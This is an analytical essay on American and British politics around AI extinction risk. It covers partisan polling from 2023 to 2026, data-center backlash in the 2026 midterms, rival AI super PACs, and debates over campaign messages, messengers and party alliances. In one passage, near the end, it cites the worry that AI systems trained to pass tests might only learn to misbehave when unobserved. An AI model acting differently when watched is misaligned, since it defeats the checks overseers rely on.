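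This may become impossible after a certain point. *Polarization and tipping points* (2021), by Macy and others, describes a computer model of a legislature in which members move towards colleagues they agree with and away from the rest. The modellers then introduced a threat to everyone, such as a pandemic. In some simulations the parties stayed apart even after they reversed the conditions that had divided the parties. Real politicians can do things that simulated ones can't, as Nixon did, but outside campaigners can't rely on that. They can recruit allies from both parties much more easily before either has taken a position.

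## Extinction risk from AI between left and right

In 2023, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum about YouGov's poll was titled *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*. Opinion has since partly polarized. Liberals are now much more likely than conservatives to fear that AI will end humanity, which they weren't in 2023. According to the second premise of the pessimistic argument, the first messages that many people heard were dismissive or politically coloured. There were plenty of such messages in 2023 and 2024, but they don't explain the split very well.

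### The dismissals of 2023 and 2024

Critics on the left mostly complained that talk of extinction distracted people from harm that AI companies were already doing. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had together written a well-known critical paper on language models, replied to the open letter of March 2023. They agreed with some of its proposals but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wanted regulators to deal with exploited workers, stolen data and the concentration of power in a few companies. Others made the charge Kross had come across, that the industry was inventing the danger so it could write its own rules.

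On the right, critics worried more about censorship and regulation. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who later supported Donald Trump, wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity was "a profound category error". He expected rules for AI to develop as rules for social media had, and urged readers not to let "the thought police suppress AI". In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which they said "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology".

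Critics on the left who dismissed the warnings thought the companies gained from them. Those on the right usually thought the government and people who wanted to police speech gained, though some suspected the companies too. J. D. Vance, then a Republican senator, told a hearing in July 2024 that he worried when the heads of large technology firms asked Congress to regulate AI quickly, because the rules might protect those firms from competitors.

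Voters could not easily tell which party feared extinction from AI. Biden, a Democrat, ordered the makers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, while critics to his left called the danger hype. Elon Musk signed the open letter asking for a pause and then became one of Trump's biggest donors.

### An issue without a side

In 2023, YouGov found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. The dismissals had either reached few people on each side or put off about as many liberals as conservatives.

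In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues examined why AI had not divided voters as other economic upheavals had. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024, just before Trump won his second term. They asked about jobs and automation, not extinction.

Some participants read a statement by a fictitious politician. In one version, the politician promised that AI would bring growth and new jobs. In another, he warned of worse jobs and promised to protect workers, and a third version combined the two. The control group read nothing. Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene, and could support one of three real petitions on Change.org, each matching one of the statements.

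| | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| No statement | 64% | 45% |
| Effect of the hopeful statement | −2.6 points | −3 points |
| Effect of the gloomy statement | +6.7 points | No clear effect |
| Effect of the balanced statement | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |

The effects did not differ significantly by political ideology. The statements also tended to weaken people's existing beliefs. The gloomy one raised concern about jobs mostly among optimists, and the hopeful one lowered it among pessimists. Battiston and colleagues concluded that politicians had good reason to avoid the subject, because parties look for issues that divide voters and bring out supporters, and this one seemed to do neither.

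That conclusion is a little too broad. The gloomy statement is the closest to a warning, and it did not make people less willing to sign. More important, the fictitious politician had no party, so the experiment does not show what happens when Democrats argue one way about AI and Republicans the other. The coloured statements in Macy and colleagues' experiment suggest that this could make a large difference.

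In a follow-up about two months later, with 2,991 of the participants, the statements no longer had any detectable effect on policy preferences. But about a quarter said they had looked for a political leader's position on AI or automation, though the parties had hardly begun to provide such cues.

In 2025, Republicans and Democrats were still about equally concerned, at least about AI in general. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. They differed widely in how much they trusted the United States to regulate AI.

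That October, the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans about 16 possible problems with AI. In *Study Report*, Travis M. found that people's politics did not predict how concerned they were overall, and wrote that concern about AI "has not been politicized. Yet." The regression included three overlapping measures of conservatism, which makes it harder to detect an effect of any one of them. But the results for individual issues were similar. More conservative people were slightly less worried about inequality and bias, with correlations of −0.22 and −0.16, and there was no notable link for the other 14 issues, including superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at essentially everything) and handing over more and more control to AI. A sample of 403 is usually large enough to detect a correlation of 0.14, so the survey would probably have detected a strong link between politics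 and fear of superintelligence.

### The gap opens

The first signs of a political split over AI came as worry rose faster among liberals than among voters overall. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, seven points more than two years earlier. The rise was 13 points among liberals, 11 among independents and 10 among Democrats, so worry among Republicans must have changed much less.

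Two polls from around the beginning of March 2026 seem to conflict on which side was more afraid. When YouGov asked about "a technology" causing the end of the human race, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. When Fox News asked about AI eventually taking control of humans, 52% of all voters were extremely or very concerned, compared with 58% of Republicans and 63% of very conservative voters (Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*). Democrats may have taken "a technology" to mean nuclear weapons, and conservatives may dislike the thought of anything taking control of them, whether or not it would then kill them. These are guesses, but the polls suggest that conservatives' fears depend a lot on how the danger is described.

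Even in the YouGov survey, the parties were only nine points apart on extinction, compared with 36 on technology's effect on the environment and 26 on its effect on economic inequality. Republicans were more worried than Democrats about technology's effect on moral values.

People can also fear AI and like it. In April 2026, 57% of Republicans who identified with Trump's "Make America Great Again" movement had a favourable opinion of AI, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*. A month and a half earlier, 61% of the movement's supporters were extremely or very concerned that AI would take control of humans. If the two samples are comparable, at least 18% of the movement's supporters held both opinions. Among Democrats, 61% had an unfavourable opinion of AI. On handling AI, 51% of voters trusted the Democrats more and 46% the Republicans, a difference within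 the margin of error.

By September the gap on extinction was much wider. YouGov now found 61% of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 44% of conservatives. In a poll later that month, reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. In October, The Pulse of NH reported that 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans in the ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos poll saw a high risk of extinction. Politico's September poll found a smaller gap between Harris and Trump voters.

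| Date | Source | Opinion | Left | Right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | YouGov | Concerned that AI will end humanity | Liberals 42% | Conservatives 45% | −3 |
| June 2025 | Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI | Democrats 51% | Republicans 50% | 1 |
| February–March 2026 | YouGov | Concerned that a technology will end humanity | Democrats 46% | Republicans 37% | 9 |
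| September 2026 | YouGov | Concerned that AI will end humanity | Liberals 61% | Conservatives 44% | 17 |
| 18–21 September 2026 | YouGov | AI's risks are very serious | Democrats 53% | Republicans 29% | 24 |
| 9–13 October 2026 | The Pulse of NH | High risk of human extinction from AI | Democrats 40% | Republicans 24% | 16 |

Only the first and fourth rows give answers to the same question, so the table can't show exactly when the split began. But there was a split by the autumn of 2026, with a gap of 16 or 17 points. That is wider than the average gap in the worlds where Macy and colleagues hid the parties' opinions, and about half the 2008 gap on whether global warming had begun.

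### Who moved, and why

Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 19 points among liberals and fell by one point among conservatives. The one-point drop is too small to mean anything, so conservatives didn't turn against the warning.

Independents seem to have moved too. In September, 45% of them called AI's risks very serious, and in October 34% saw a high risk of extinction. Both figures are closer to the Democrats' than to the Republicans'. Judging from the latest polls alone, the gap between the parties could be due to unusual calm among Republicans as easily as to unusual worry among Democrats.

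One possible answer is that people trust the government less when the other party runs it. Biden was president in 2023, when conservatives were slightly more worried, and Trump was president in 2026. In YouGov's early 2026 survey, 50% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats trusted the US government to use technology responsibly. People who trust the government to keep AI under control have less reason to fear AI. If this is the main cause, the gap should shrink or reverse when a Democrat next becomes president.

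Some people may also have changed their political label rather than their opinion. Someone who comes to hate the AI companies and sees their owners paying for Republican campaigns may start identifying as liberal. But this can hardly account for 19 points.

The most obvious explanation is that conservatives heard the summer's news along with cues from their own leaders not to worry, and might otherwise have become as frightened as liberals did. The polls fit this explanation, but they would look the same if conservatives had paid less attention to the news.

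### Sanders, Bannon and Trump

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who usually sides with the Democrats, proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. Blaze Media reports that Trump rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead the AI race. Trump has also called warnings about AI a "hoax". Yet he then met technology leaders at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves.

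On 15 September Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, headlined a forum in Washington called the Pro-Human Assembly. A voter who saw them on the same bill would have struggled to say whether the issue belonged to the left or the right. According to Common Dreams, Sanders said Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties, called Trump's ignorance of AI "truly embarrassing", and complained that a handful of the world's richest people were making the decisions. But a Republican who heard only a clip of the speech would have heard a left-wing senator attacking billionaires and a Republican president.

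Merkley and Stecula think Democrats drove Republicans away from climate action in much the same way. With AI, however, some prominent Republicans also want action. Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah introduced legislation on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks. Byron Donalds, who has since won Florida's governorship, publicly supported state AI rules. But most Republican voters hear much more from Trump than from Maloy or Donalds.

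These signals can't have started the split, because worry had already risen faster among liberals by December 2025, nine months before Sanders proposed his bill. The signals may have widened the split, but nobody polled the same people before and after them.

### What the exit polls asked

Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger about data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, helped them. Voters approved limits on building data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026).

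In the NBC News exit poll, 56% of voters called the issue, either data centers or AI and data centers together, depending on the account, a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and 65% of those people voted Democratic. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* gives the first description of the question, and Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* gives the second. Neither version mentions extinction.

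Suppose Democrats won 53 of every 100 votes. Of the 56 voters who called the issue important, about 36 (65%) voted Democratic, which leaves 17 Democratic votes among the other 44 (39%). This gap could mean that the issue of AI won Democrats the election. It could also mean that people who had already decided to vote Democratic for other reasons then agreed that an issue their candidates kept talking about was important.

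Voters had many other reasons for their choice. According to CBS News (2026), Trump's approval rating was 38%, and about nine voters in ten called government corruption a major factor in their vote. About as many said the same of the cost of living. Voters could call any number of issues major, so 56% is less impressive than it sounds. When they had to pick one issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) describes a separate survey of about 80,000 voters, in which about four in ten said they were voting to express opposition to Trump.

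Republicans' votes give some reason to doubt that data centers decided how people voted. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republican voters also opposed having a data center built in their community, and most of them voted Republican anyway. An August survey of 1,000 adults did find that opponents of local data centers were more likely to intend to vote Democratic, even after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. But it doesn't show whether the opposition or the voting intention came first.

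The same survey asked people to explain their opposition in their own words.

| Reason for opposing data centers | Share who gave it |
|---|---|
| Harm to the environment | 28% |
| Noise and other effects on quality of life | 15% |
| Distrust of AI and its industry | 13% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

Extinction is not on the list. Some of the 13% may have had it in mind, and one person wanted AI "proven safe" before anyone deployed it on a massive scale. But most opponents were thinking about water, noise and electricity, and might object just as strongly to a data center that only ran a shopping website.

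Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* calls fear of extinction and opposition to data centers "two distinct channels of opposition". They overlap somewhat, since CBS News found that people who expect AI to do more harm than good oppose data centers nearby. Still, a campaigner can't honestly tell a politician that voters rejected superintelligence in November, because nobody asked them about it.

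The exit polls show that AI is no longer an obscure subject and that many voters will call it a reason for their vote. NDTV Profit reports that two-thirds told NBC's pollsters AI would do society more harm than good. To learn whether extinction mattered, the pollsters could have asked half of the voters about data centers and the other half about the danger that AI might kill everyone. Better still, they could have asked the second half to name the reasons for their vote before anyone mentioned AI.

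The ballot measures are equally hard to interpret. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), which opposes national bans on data centers, points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some only required an approval or dealt with zoning. But Sanders cited the results in calling for a national ban. A town that doesn't want a data center may not mind if it is built in the next state, which would not slow down AI.

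### The rival funders

Two networks of super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections, fought over AI policy in 2026. Leading the Future, whose donors include Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wants light regulation. Public First, backed by Anthropic and its chief executive Dario Amodei, wants stricter rules. It is not the London polling firm of the same name. Each network supported both Democrats and Republicans.

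| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Reported spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Winners when NDTV Profit reported | 41 | 10 |
| Share who won | 85% | 59% |

Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, where almost any nominee of the dominant party would have won, so the last row is weak evidence that voters preferred candidates backed by the industry's allies. Shortly before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races.

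The two networks' biggest contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him while Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Bores lost. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is poor evidence that voters there disliked the cause.

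In the general election, two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. In a tally of the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. This suggests that being a Republican in 2026 mattered more than which side of the AI debate paid for a candidate's advertisements.

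*Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that the two networks' television and digital advertisements largely avoided the subject of AI, so they would not have tested a message about extinction in any case. Public First evidently thought it could elect people who would regulate AI without asking voters to think about AI. That may be good tactics, but more than $100 million of political spending taught very few people anything about the danger.

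A few candidates were more open. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligence and for a new federal agency to regulate AI. He also called AI the most important issue of the election, but tied it to jobs and the cost of living.

### Will Republicans change course?

Earlier in the year, the Republican committee for Senate races had warned that data centers were an "anchor" around the neck of Jon Husted, the party's candidate in Ohio, who then lost. After the election, Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist who works with technology firms, said that the party's message on AI had turned voters off and that the "beat China" message had failed where it was most needed (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

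Changing course may not be enough to win these voters back. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott once promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development" but later said it would stop issuing new permits for data centers. His opponent told voters that the pause was in name only, and she beat him. He might have lost anyway in such a bad year for his party, but other Republicans could conclude that changing position late earns little credit with voters.

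Republicans could turn against data centers without becoming more worried about extinction. A senator can protect his constituents' water and electricity bills while still saying that America must build superintelligence first. He might even find this attractive, because it would satisfy angry voters without upsetting Trump. Republicans who, like Maloy, talk about what AI itself might do are more useful to people who fear extinction.

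Democrats have good reason to keep the issue for themselves. In Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), published at the end of September, 71% preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, and independents sided with Democrats on both AI and the economy. Representative Greg Casar, who leads the House progressives, wants the new House majority to protect Americans from "AI billionaires". Few Republicans will want to join a campaign against "AI billionaires", even if they would vote for some of the same laws.

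### The order of events

Liberals' concern rose by 19 points, even though many of the dismissals of extinction risk came from their own side. If first impressions fixed opinion, liberals should have been hard to frighten. Most liberals don't argue about AI online, so many of the newly worried may never have heard the dismissals. But a rise this large would be very surprising if dismissal had been both common and lasting on the left.

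The pessimists have a better case with conservatives, whose level of concern has barely changed. But that level was 45% to begin with, which was higher than the liberals' figure at the time. If conservatives have kept a first impression, it was about as likely to have been the warning as the dismissal.

The second premise is therefore more plausible now than when Kross wrote. In January 2024 the parties had not taken clear sides on extinction, and someone new to the subject could have heard about it from a person with no obvious politics. In November 2026 a young voter in Georgia may have first heard about it from Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator, who said in his victory speech that "tech titans build bunkers" while warning that the AI they are creating risks human extinction. Ossoff was not dismissing the danger, and much of what he said is true, but a Republican who first hears of the risk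 from him will learn of it as something Democrats say about billionaires.

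## Choosing the message, the messenger and the audience

If a Republican first hears about extinction risk from AI in a Democrat's victory speech, changing the speaker may help more than changing the argument. People who agree about the danger still disagree about whom to warn, what to tell them, who should speak and whether to side with a party. They argue mostly from experience and analogy, because researchers have directly compared few of the strategies.

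### The public or the people in charge

*The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, a February 2025 LessWrong post, argues that campaigners should stop trying to persuade experts, officials and people who debate AI online. It says that most of those who cared had already made up their minds, and that the American officials who mattered took their lead from Elon Musk and J. D. Vance. According to the post, the general public was still undecided, and many people thought that AI was only a chatbot and that programmers had written and understood every line of it. Campaigners could tell them that nobody fully understands how these systems work, which would be new and alarming to them and requires no theory to explain. The post adds that people had recently taken a small risk of disaster seriously, when an asteroid seemed to have a 3% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032.

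The post was too pessimistic about experts and officials. One commenter replied that AI researchers change their minds all the time as evidence comes in. That summer, 99 senators voted to strike down a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. When an interviewer asked Vance whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Vance had evidently thought about the question. Soares, who quotes this answer in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, took it as a good sign, while some of his friends took it as a bad one.

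*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) argues that most of the people who explain and enforce AI policy don't believe the problem exists. It would start with the most influential of them, who it says number in the hundreds. They are a good audience for honest persuasion because a campaigner can spend an hour with an official, answer objections and come back later to correct a mistake.

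ControlAI, a British campaign group, has talked to lawmakers about extinction, although some people had advised it to talk about "current issues" instead. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, reports that the group briefed more than 150 UK lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 supported its campaign on binding regulation, extinction and superintelligence. This is good evidence that lawmakers will listen to talk of extinction, but those who accept a meeting are probably more sympathetic than the rest, and Parliament has well over a thousand members. Supporting a campaign is also much easier for a politician than passing a law, and Britain's AI bill was still stalled in the summer of 2026.

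Officials who are privately convinced may do nothing if they think voters don't care, and they hear from the other side more often. According to *The bottleneck is political will not research*, another version of the same essay, the industry had seven times as many meetings about AI with the European Commission in 2023 as civil society did. ControlAI writes to politicians and also buys advertisements aimed at the public.

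Kross would begin with people who don't follow AI. Such people were easier to find in January 2024 than in September 2026, when about seven in ten Americans said they had followed the news about the companies' calls for a slowdown. Reaching non-voters also seems a slow way to influence a government. But Anton Leicht, an AI policy writer who opposes building a mass movement, makes a point in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) that supports Kross's approach. Politicians court 5,000 activists because they take them as a sign of what many other people feel, not for their 5,000 votes. Someone who turns up at a political meeting for the first time is an unusually good sign of this.

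A commenter on *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy* described people in this audience whose bosses make them use AI tools that don't work and then blame them for the results. A campaigner who tells them that AI is improving fast sounds like their boss. They may dislike AI intensely and still refuse to believe that it could become powerful.

### When to protest

*The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy* expresses concern that street protests have come too early, and that PauseAI, a group campaigning to halt advanced AI development, might make "those crazy fringe protestors" the first thing people associate with the danger. The post calls such a first impression lethal to later persuasion, which is too strong. A passer-by who glances at placards and walks on has formed no opinion to defend, and will probably forget them.

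Its better argument is that protests grow when each one shows more people that they wouldn't be alone. Suppose 30 people will protest whatever anyone else does, another 30 will join once they see 30, and another 100 will join once they see 60. Attendance then goes from 30 to 60 to 160. If those last 100 people need to see 200 others first, attendance stops at 60, however many protests there are. In the comments, a PauseAI organiser said that attendance in San Francisco had stayed between 25 and 40, although the group had added other cities.

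The organiser argued that small protests are the only way to get big ones. Another commenter, who had helped with protests against an American internet bill and a German railway station, recalled that both were large almost from the start. A third said the German protests drew on decades of environmental campaigning. If so, a campaign needs organisations that are ready to act when something happens, and it can build those through meetings as well as marches.

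### What to say first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares is president, openly states that its objective is to get major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide (MIRI, 2024). A campaign with that aim has to talk about extinction, because no smaller harm would justify a shutdown. People worried about smaller harms may settle for less, such as a wall to block a data centre's noise or an age limit for chatbots.

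Soares judges whether you have spoken plainly by whether you have named what you think is the key issue. He is happy to tell a senator that they needn't agree, and that they can work together where their interests overlap. But he also suggests asking dismissive people what they know that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI laboratories don't. A commenter on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* warned that if you treat a disputed claim as obvious, listeners wonder whether you think they are idiots and find it awkward to ask why you believe it. The question about Nobel laureates has the same fault, and it also invites the listener to find a laureate who disagrees.

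*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), by a technology founder new to AI safety, argues for starting with harms people can already see. Its main evidence is a randomised trial that the research group Social Change Lab ran in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. After people had read about one of several harms, the researchers measured their willingness to act. On this index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

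This is stronger evidence than a ranking of slogans, because participants spent time reading about a harm and some of them took action afterwards. Like the American ranking, it puts extinction last, though jobs did much worse in Britain. But the 14 is a score on an index, not the percentage of people who would act. The petition was also about regulation in general, and someone who signs that might not sign one for a halt.

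The post finds the same pattern outside the laboratory. About 300 people came to PauseAI's biggest protest, in London in February 2026, while more than 1,800 signed a petition that stopped a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. The comparison is unfair because signing is easier than marching and the townspeople were defending their own homes.

Campaigners who begin with present harms need a way to move from those harms to extinction risk. The post's model is the British campaign that followed the death of Molly Russell, a girl whose father spoke publicly about the harmful material Instagram's algorithm had shown her. The later Online Safety Act covered much more than such material, and ministers can extend it without starting again. Similarly, rules that make companies test chatbots before children use them might later apply to more dangerous systems. The post admits that nobody has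 proved this will work for AI.

Sometimes a campaign doesn't move beyond the harm it started with. American activists won bans on facial recognition in cities such as San Francisco, but Waging Nonviolence (2025) described such victories as disparate and localised, and not yet a movement about AI's larger risks. The focus groups that heard about jobs and data centres in July 2026 didn't find catastrophe believable until they also heard about the attack on Hugging Face. So a campaign that begins with present harms still has to explain the larger danger eventually, and should expect some supporters to leave when it does.

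One commenter on *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* thought the risk was massively overblown. They would not join a movement concerned only with extinction, because they thought it would help AI companies with their marketing, but they would join one about plainly visible harms. Someone like this could be an ally on testing laws without being persuaded about extinction, but would have good reason to feel used if campaigners hid their main worry until the third meeting. Campaigners can avoid this by saying at the outset that many members fear extinction, others don't, and all of them want the same law.

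Kross's narrow call for caution lies between these two approaches. It mentions extinction, but the listener has to accept very little about it. It also suits public opinion, since far more Americans support independent safety standards than an immediate halt. Soares would object that a mild request makes a terrible danger sound unreal, as he thinks happened with California's safety bill. A campaigner can avoid this by asking for a rule that is easy to state and has serious consequences, such as a ban on building more powerful systems until outsiders are satisfied that people can control them. She should also say so if she expects the rule to stop development for twenty years.

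The choice of message therefore depends on the policy. A campaign for a worldwide halt has to argue that AI could cause extinction, but a campaign for independent testing can start with whichever fear the audience already has.

### Who should say it

The heads of AI companies get more attention than anyone else and know what their labs are building. But about three-quarters of Americans have little or no trust in them, and their warnings did not move conservatives in the July focus groups. A listener who thinks a chief executive is selling something may decide the danger is part of the sales pitch and dismiss the next person who mentions it.

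A company head who warns of extinction also leaves people wondering why he is still building AI. In an example Soares gives, he could explain, if it were true of him, that nobody should race to build superintelligence and that ideally every AI company would shut down, but that he is building it because he thinks he will do it better than the next person. Listeners may find this reasoning terrible, but they can follow it. Other speakers can then quote his statement as an admission, which is more useful than having him lead the campaign.

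Scientists are the obvious alternative messengers. In a reply to *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy*, the founder of the Existential Risk Observatory said that his group's research favoured a leading AI professor appearing on a trusted channel, and that longer items had more effect. He recommended Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and noted that Hinton made news by raising his estimate of the danger from 10% to between 10% and 20%. However, the group's tests can't show how much of the effect came from the professors, and there are also professors on the other side of the debate.

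Former employees can best answer the charge that warnings about AI are hype. They have seen the work from inside, and someone who gave up a good salary to talk about the danger is unlikely to be advertising the product. They should say whether they still own shares in the company or have joined a competitor, because people will find out. They should also separate what they saw from what they fear, since working on one system doesn't make someone an expert on extinction risk.

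Many people would rather hear from someone they know. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) quotes John Sherman, a former television producer who campaigns on extinction risk, on the need for "an army of surrogates who are regular people" speaking in their own communities. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* proposes sending campaigners to town halls, unions and churches. Transformer also reports that most of the crowd at a San Francisco protest in March 2026 were men and nearly all were white, so many Americans would have seen few people like themselves there.

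Pastors and union representatives already have trust that a visiting expert would need months to earn. But they may not be able to answer follow-up questions about how AI works, and their mistakes can spread through a congregation or union as easily as accurate information. It is safer for them to ask whether a few companies have any right to take this risk with everyone's lives, and to invite a scientist to explain the technology. Some congregations lean heavily towards one party, so a campaign that relies on churches or unions should choose groups with different political leanings.

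A messenger's past statements can also affect a campaign. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the language and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI down. Careful wording in his later speeches could not have stopped opponents from playing the clip.

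Nobody seems to have tested whether people respond differently to the same warning about AI when it comes from a chief executive, a professor, a former employee or a pastor. The experiment would be easy to run with one script, four speakers and listeners from both parties. Until somebody runs it, it is probably best to choose a speaker whom the audience already trusts and who has nothing to gain.

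### Neutrality or alliance

*The current AI strategic landscape* warns that a split between left and right would cause a lot of trouble, and considers it almost inevitable. A campaign can try to stay neutral by asking the same of every politician and judging each by their votes. It can still acknowledge differences in how the parties have voted. Neutrality lets the campaign work with both parties, but politicians tend to do more for people who helped elect them, and no campaign can stop a party leader from taking a side.

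A coalition of political opposites is harder to hold together. The defeat of the moratorium on state AI laws is the best example of its power. Leicht credits popular opposition that reached senators through Steve Bannon and the Republican Marsha Blackburn, and Democrats also voted against the moratorium. But these opponents only had to agree to reject it. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little cohesion among Hollywood writers on strike over AI, towns that oppose data centres and researchers who write about superintelligence. A ban on superintelligence might suit such a coalition better than a detailed licensing law, since its members can oppose superintelligence for different reasons.

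Different speakers can take the same request to each political camp in terms it recognises, but the speakers have to be genuine. *The current AI strategic landscape* suggests some ways to interest conservatives, but its left-wing author does not want to pretend to be one. Leicht warns in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, that obvious opportunism can hurt AI policy on both sides. A campaign that wants conservative speakers should therefore recruit conservatives and let them write their own speeches.

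The remaining option is to ally with the party that is listening. Some made-up numbers show when this is worthwhile. Suppose a law has to pass in one presidential term and survive the next, in which the two parties are equally likely to govern. If a campaign allies with one party, its law has a 60% chance of passing when that party governs and 5% when the rival does. Once passed, it has a 95% chance of surviving under the ally and 30% under the rival, or 62.5% on average. If the campaign stays neutral, its law has a 30% chance of passing and a 90% chance of surviving, whoever governs.

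| Who governs when the law comes up | Alliance: passes | Alliance: passes and survives | Neutral: passes | Neutral: passes and survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ally | 60% | 37.5% | 30% | 27% |
| The rival | 5% | about 3% | 30% | 27% |
| Either, with equal chances | 32.5% | about 20% | 30% | 27% |

With these numbers, an alliance is the better choice if the ally already governs, but the worse choice if nobody knows who will govern. An alliance also looks better to someone who expects superintelligence within a few years, because the law may not need to last long.

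Democrats are the American party that is listening, but after the 2026 midterms they control Congress and not the presidency. Donald Trump can veto their bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats could attach a measure to a spending bill that he needs, but otherwise they can't pass a law without his agreement or the votes of many Republicans. A treaty also needs two-thirds of the Senate. A president can make some international agreements without the Senate, but the next president can usually leave them. George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change after he succeeded a Democrat. An alliance with Democrats alone therefore offers a campaign for a worldwide halt very little before 2029 and nothing secure afterwards.

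Alliance can help more in states where one party controls the government, and in countries such as Britain, where a majority government can usually pass the laws it wants. Even there it isn't always necessary. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that Illinois almost unanimously passed a law requiring independent audits of AI developers. At the national level in the United States, having separate speakers make the same request looks like the best choice, because it lets Republicans agree without joining a campaign against Trump.

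### Frightened voters and bad laws

Leicht opposes a movement mainly because, even if outreach succeeds, frightened people might demand the wrong thing. He argues that the best policy on AI keeps changing as the technology does, while a movement holds on to whatever first united it. A demand to pause at the level of GPT-4, or to regulate any system trained with more than a certain amount of computing, would by now be unworkable. Road safety campaigners can use death counts to decide when to move from seat belts to speed limits, but a movement against AI couldn't count the extinctions it had prevented. It might therefore drift towards general anger at technology companies without noticing.

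A movement can also welcome changes that don't reduce the risk. Leicht points out that if companies stop releasing their most advanced models and use them only internally, this may look like a victory but make matters worse. Similarly, a company could respond to a public scare by training its systems until they stop misbehaving in tests. That would reassure the public, even though the systems might only have learned to misbehave when nobody is checking.

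Leicht also worries about losing existing support. Senators believed that opposition to the moratorium was spontaneous. If AI safety groups had visibly organised it beforehand, the other side could have called it fake. He prefers narrow organisations with a real constituency, such as Encode, a youth group that has worked on laws against sexual images of children. Research on other causes suggests that radical groups can help moderate ones if people can tell them apart, but he doubts people could if both had the same donors.

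Leicht's opponents reply that somebody will organise the public anyway. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the groups that turn up will influence what it does. Events in the autumn of 2026 support McCoy's view. Voters across the country restricted data centres, which does little to prevent extinction, without a mass movement led by people who fear extinction. Leicht was writing in September 2025, when most public concern was still latent. A year later, the public was already involved, and if those people had stayed silent, they would only have left others to explain the issue.

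*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* proposes that the public should make the issue impossible to ignore while experts write the rules. This is sensible, but the experts have to be ready. *Our current big stupid* criticizes people who work on AI policy for concentrating on what is politically possible now and not preparing for a world in which 40% of people agree with them. A frightened legislature will probably pass whatever bill is available, so campaigners should draft a good one before they try to frighten people.

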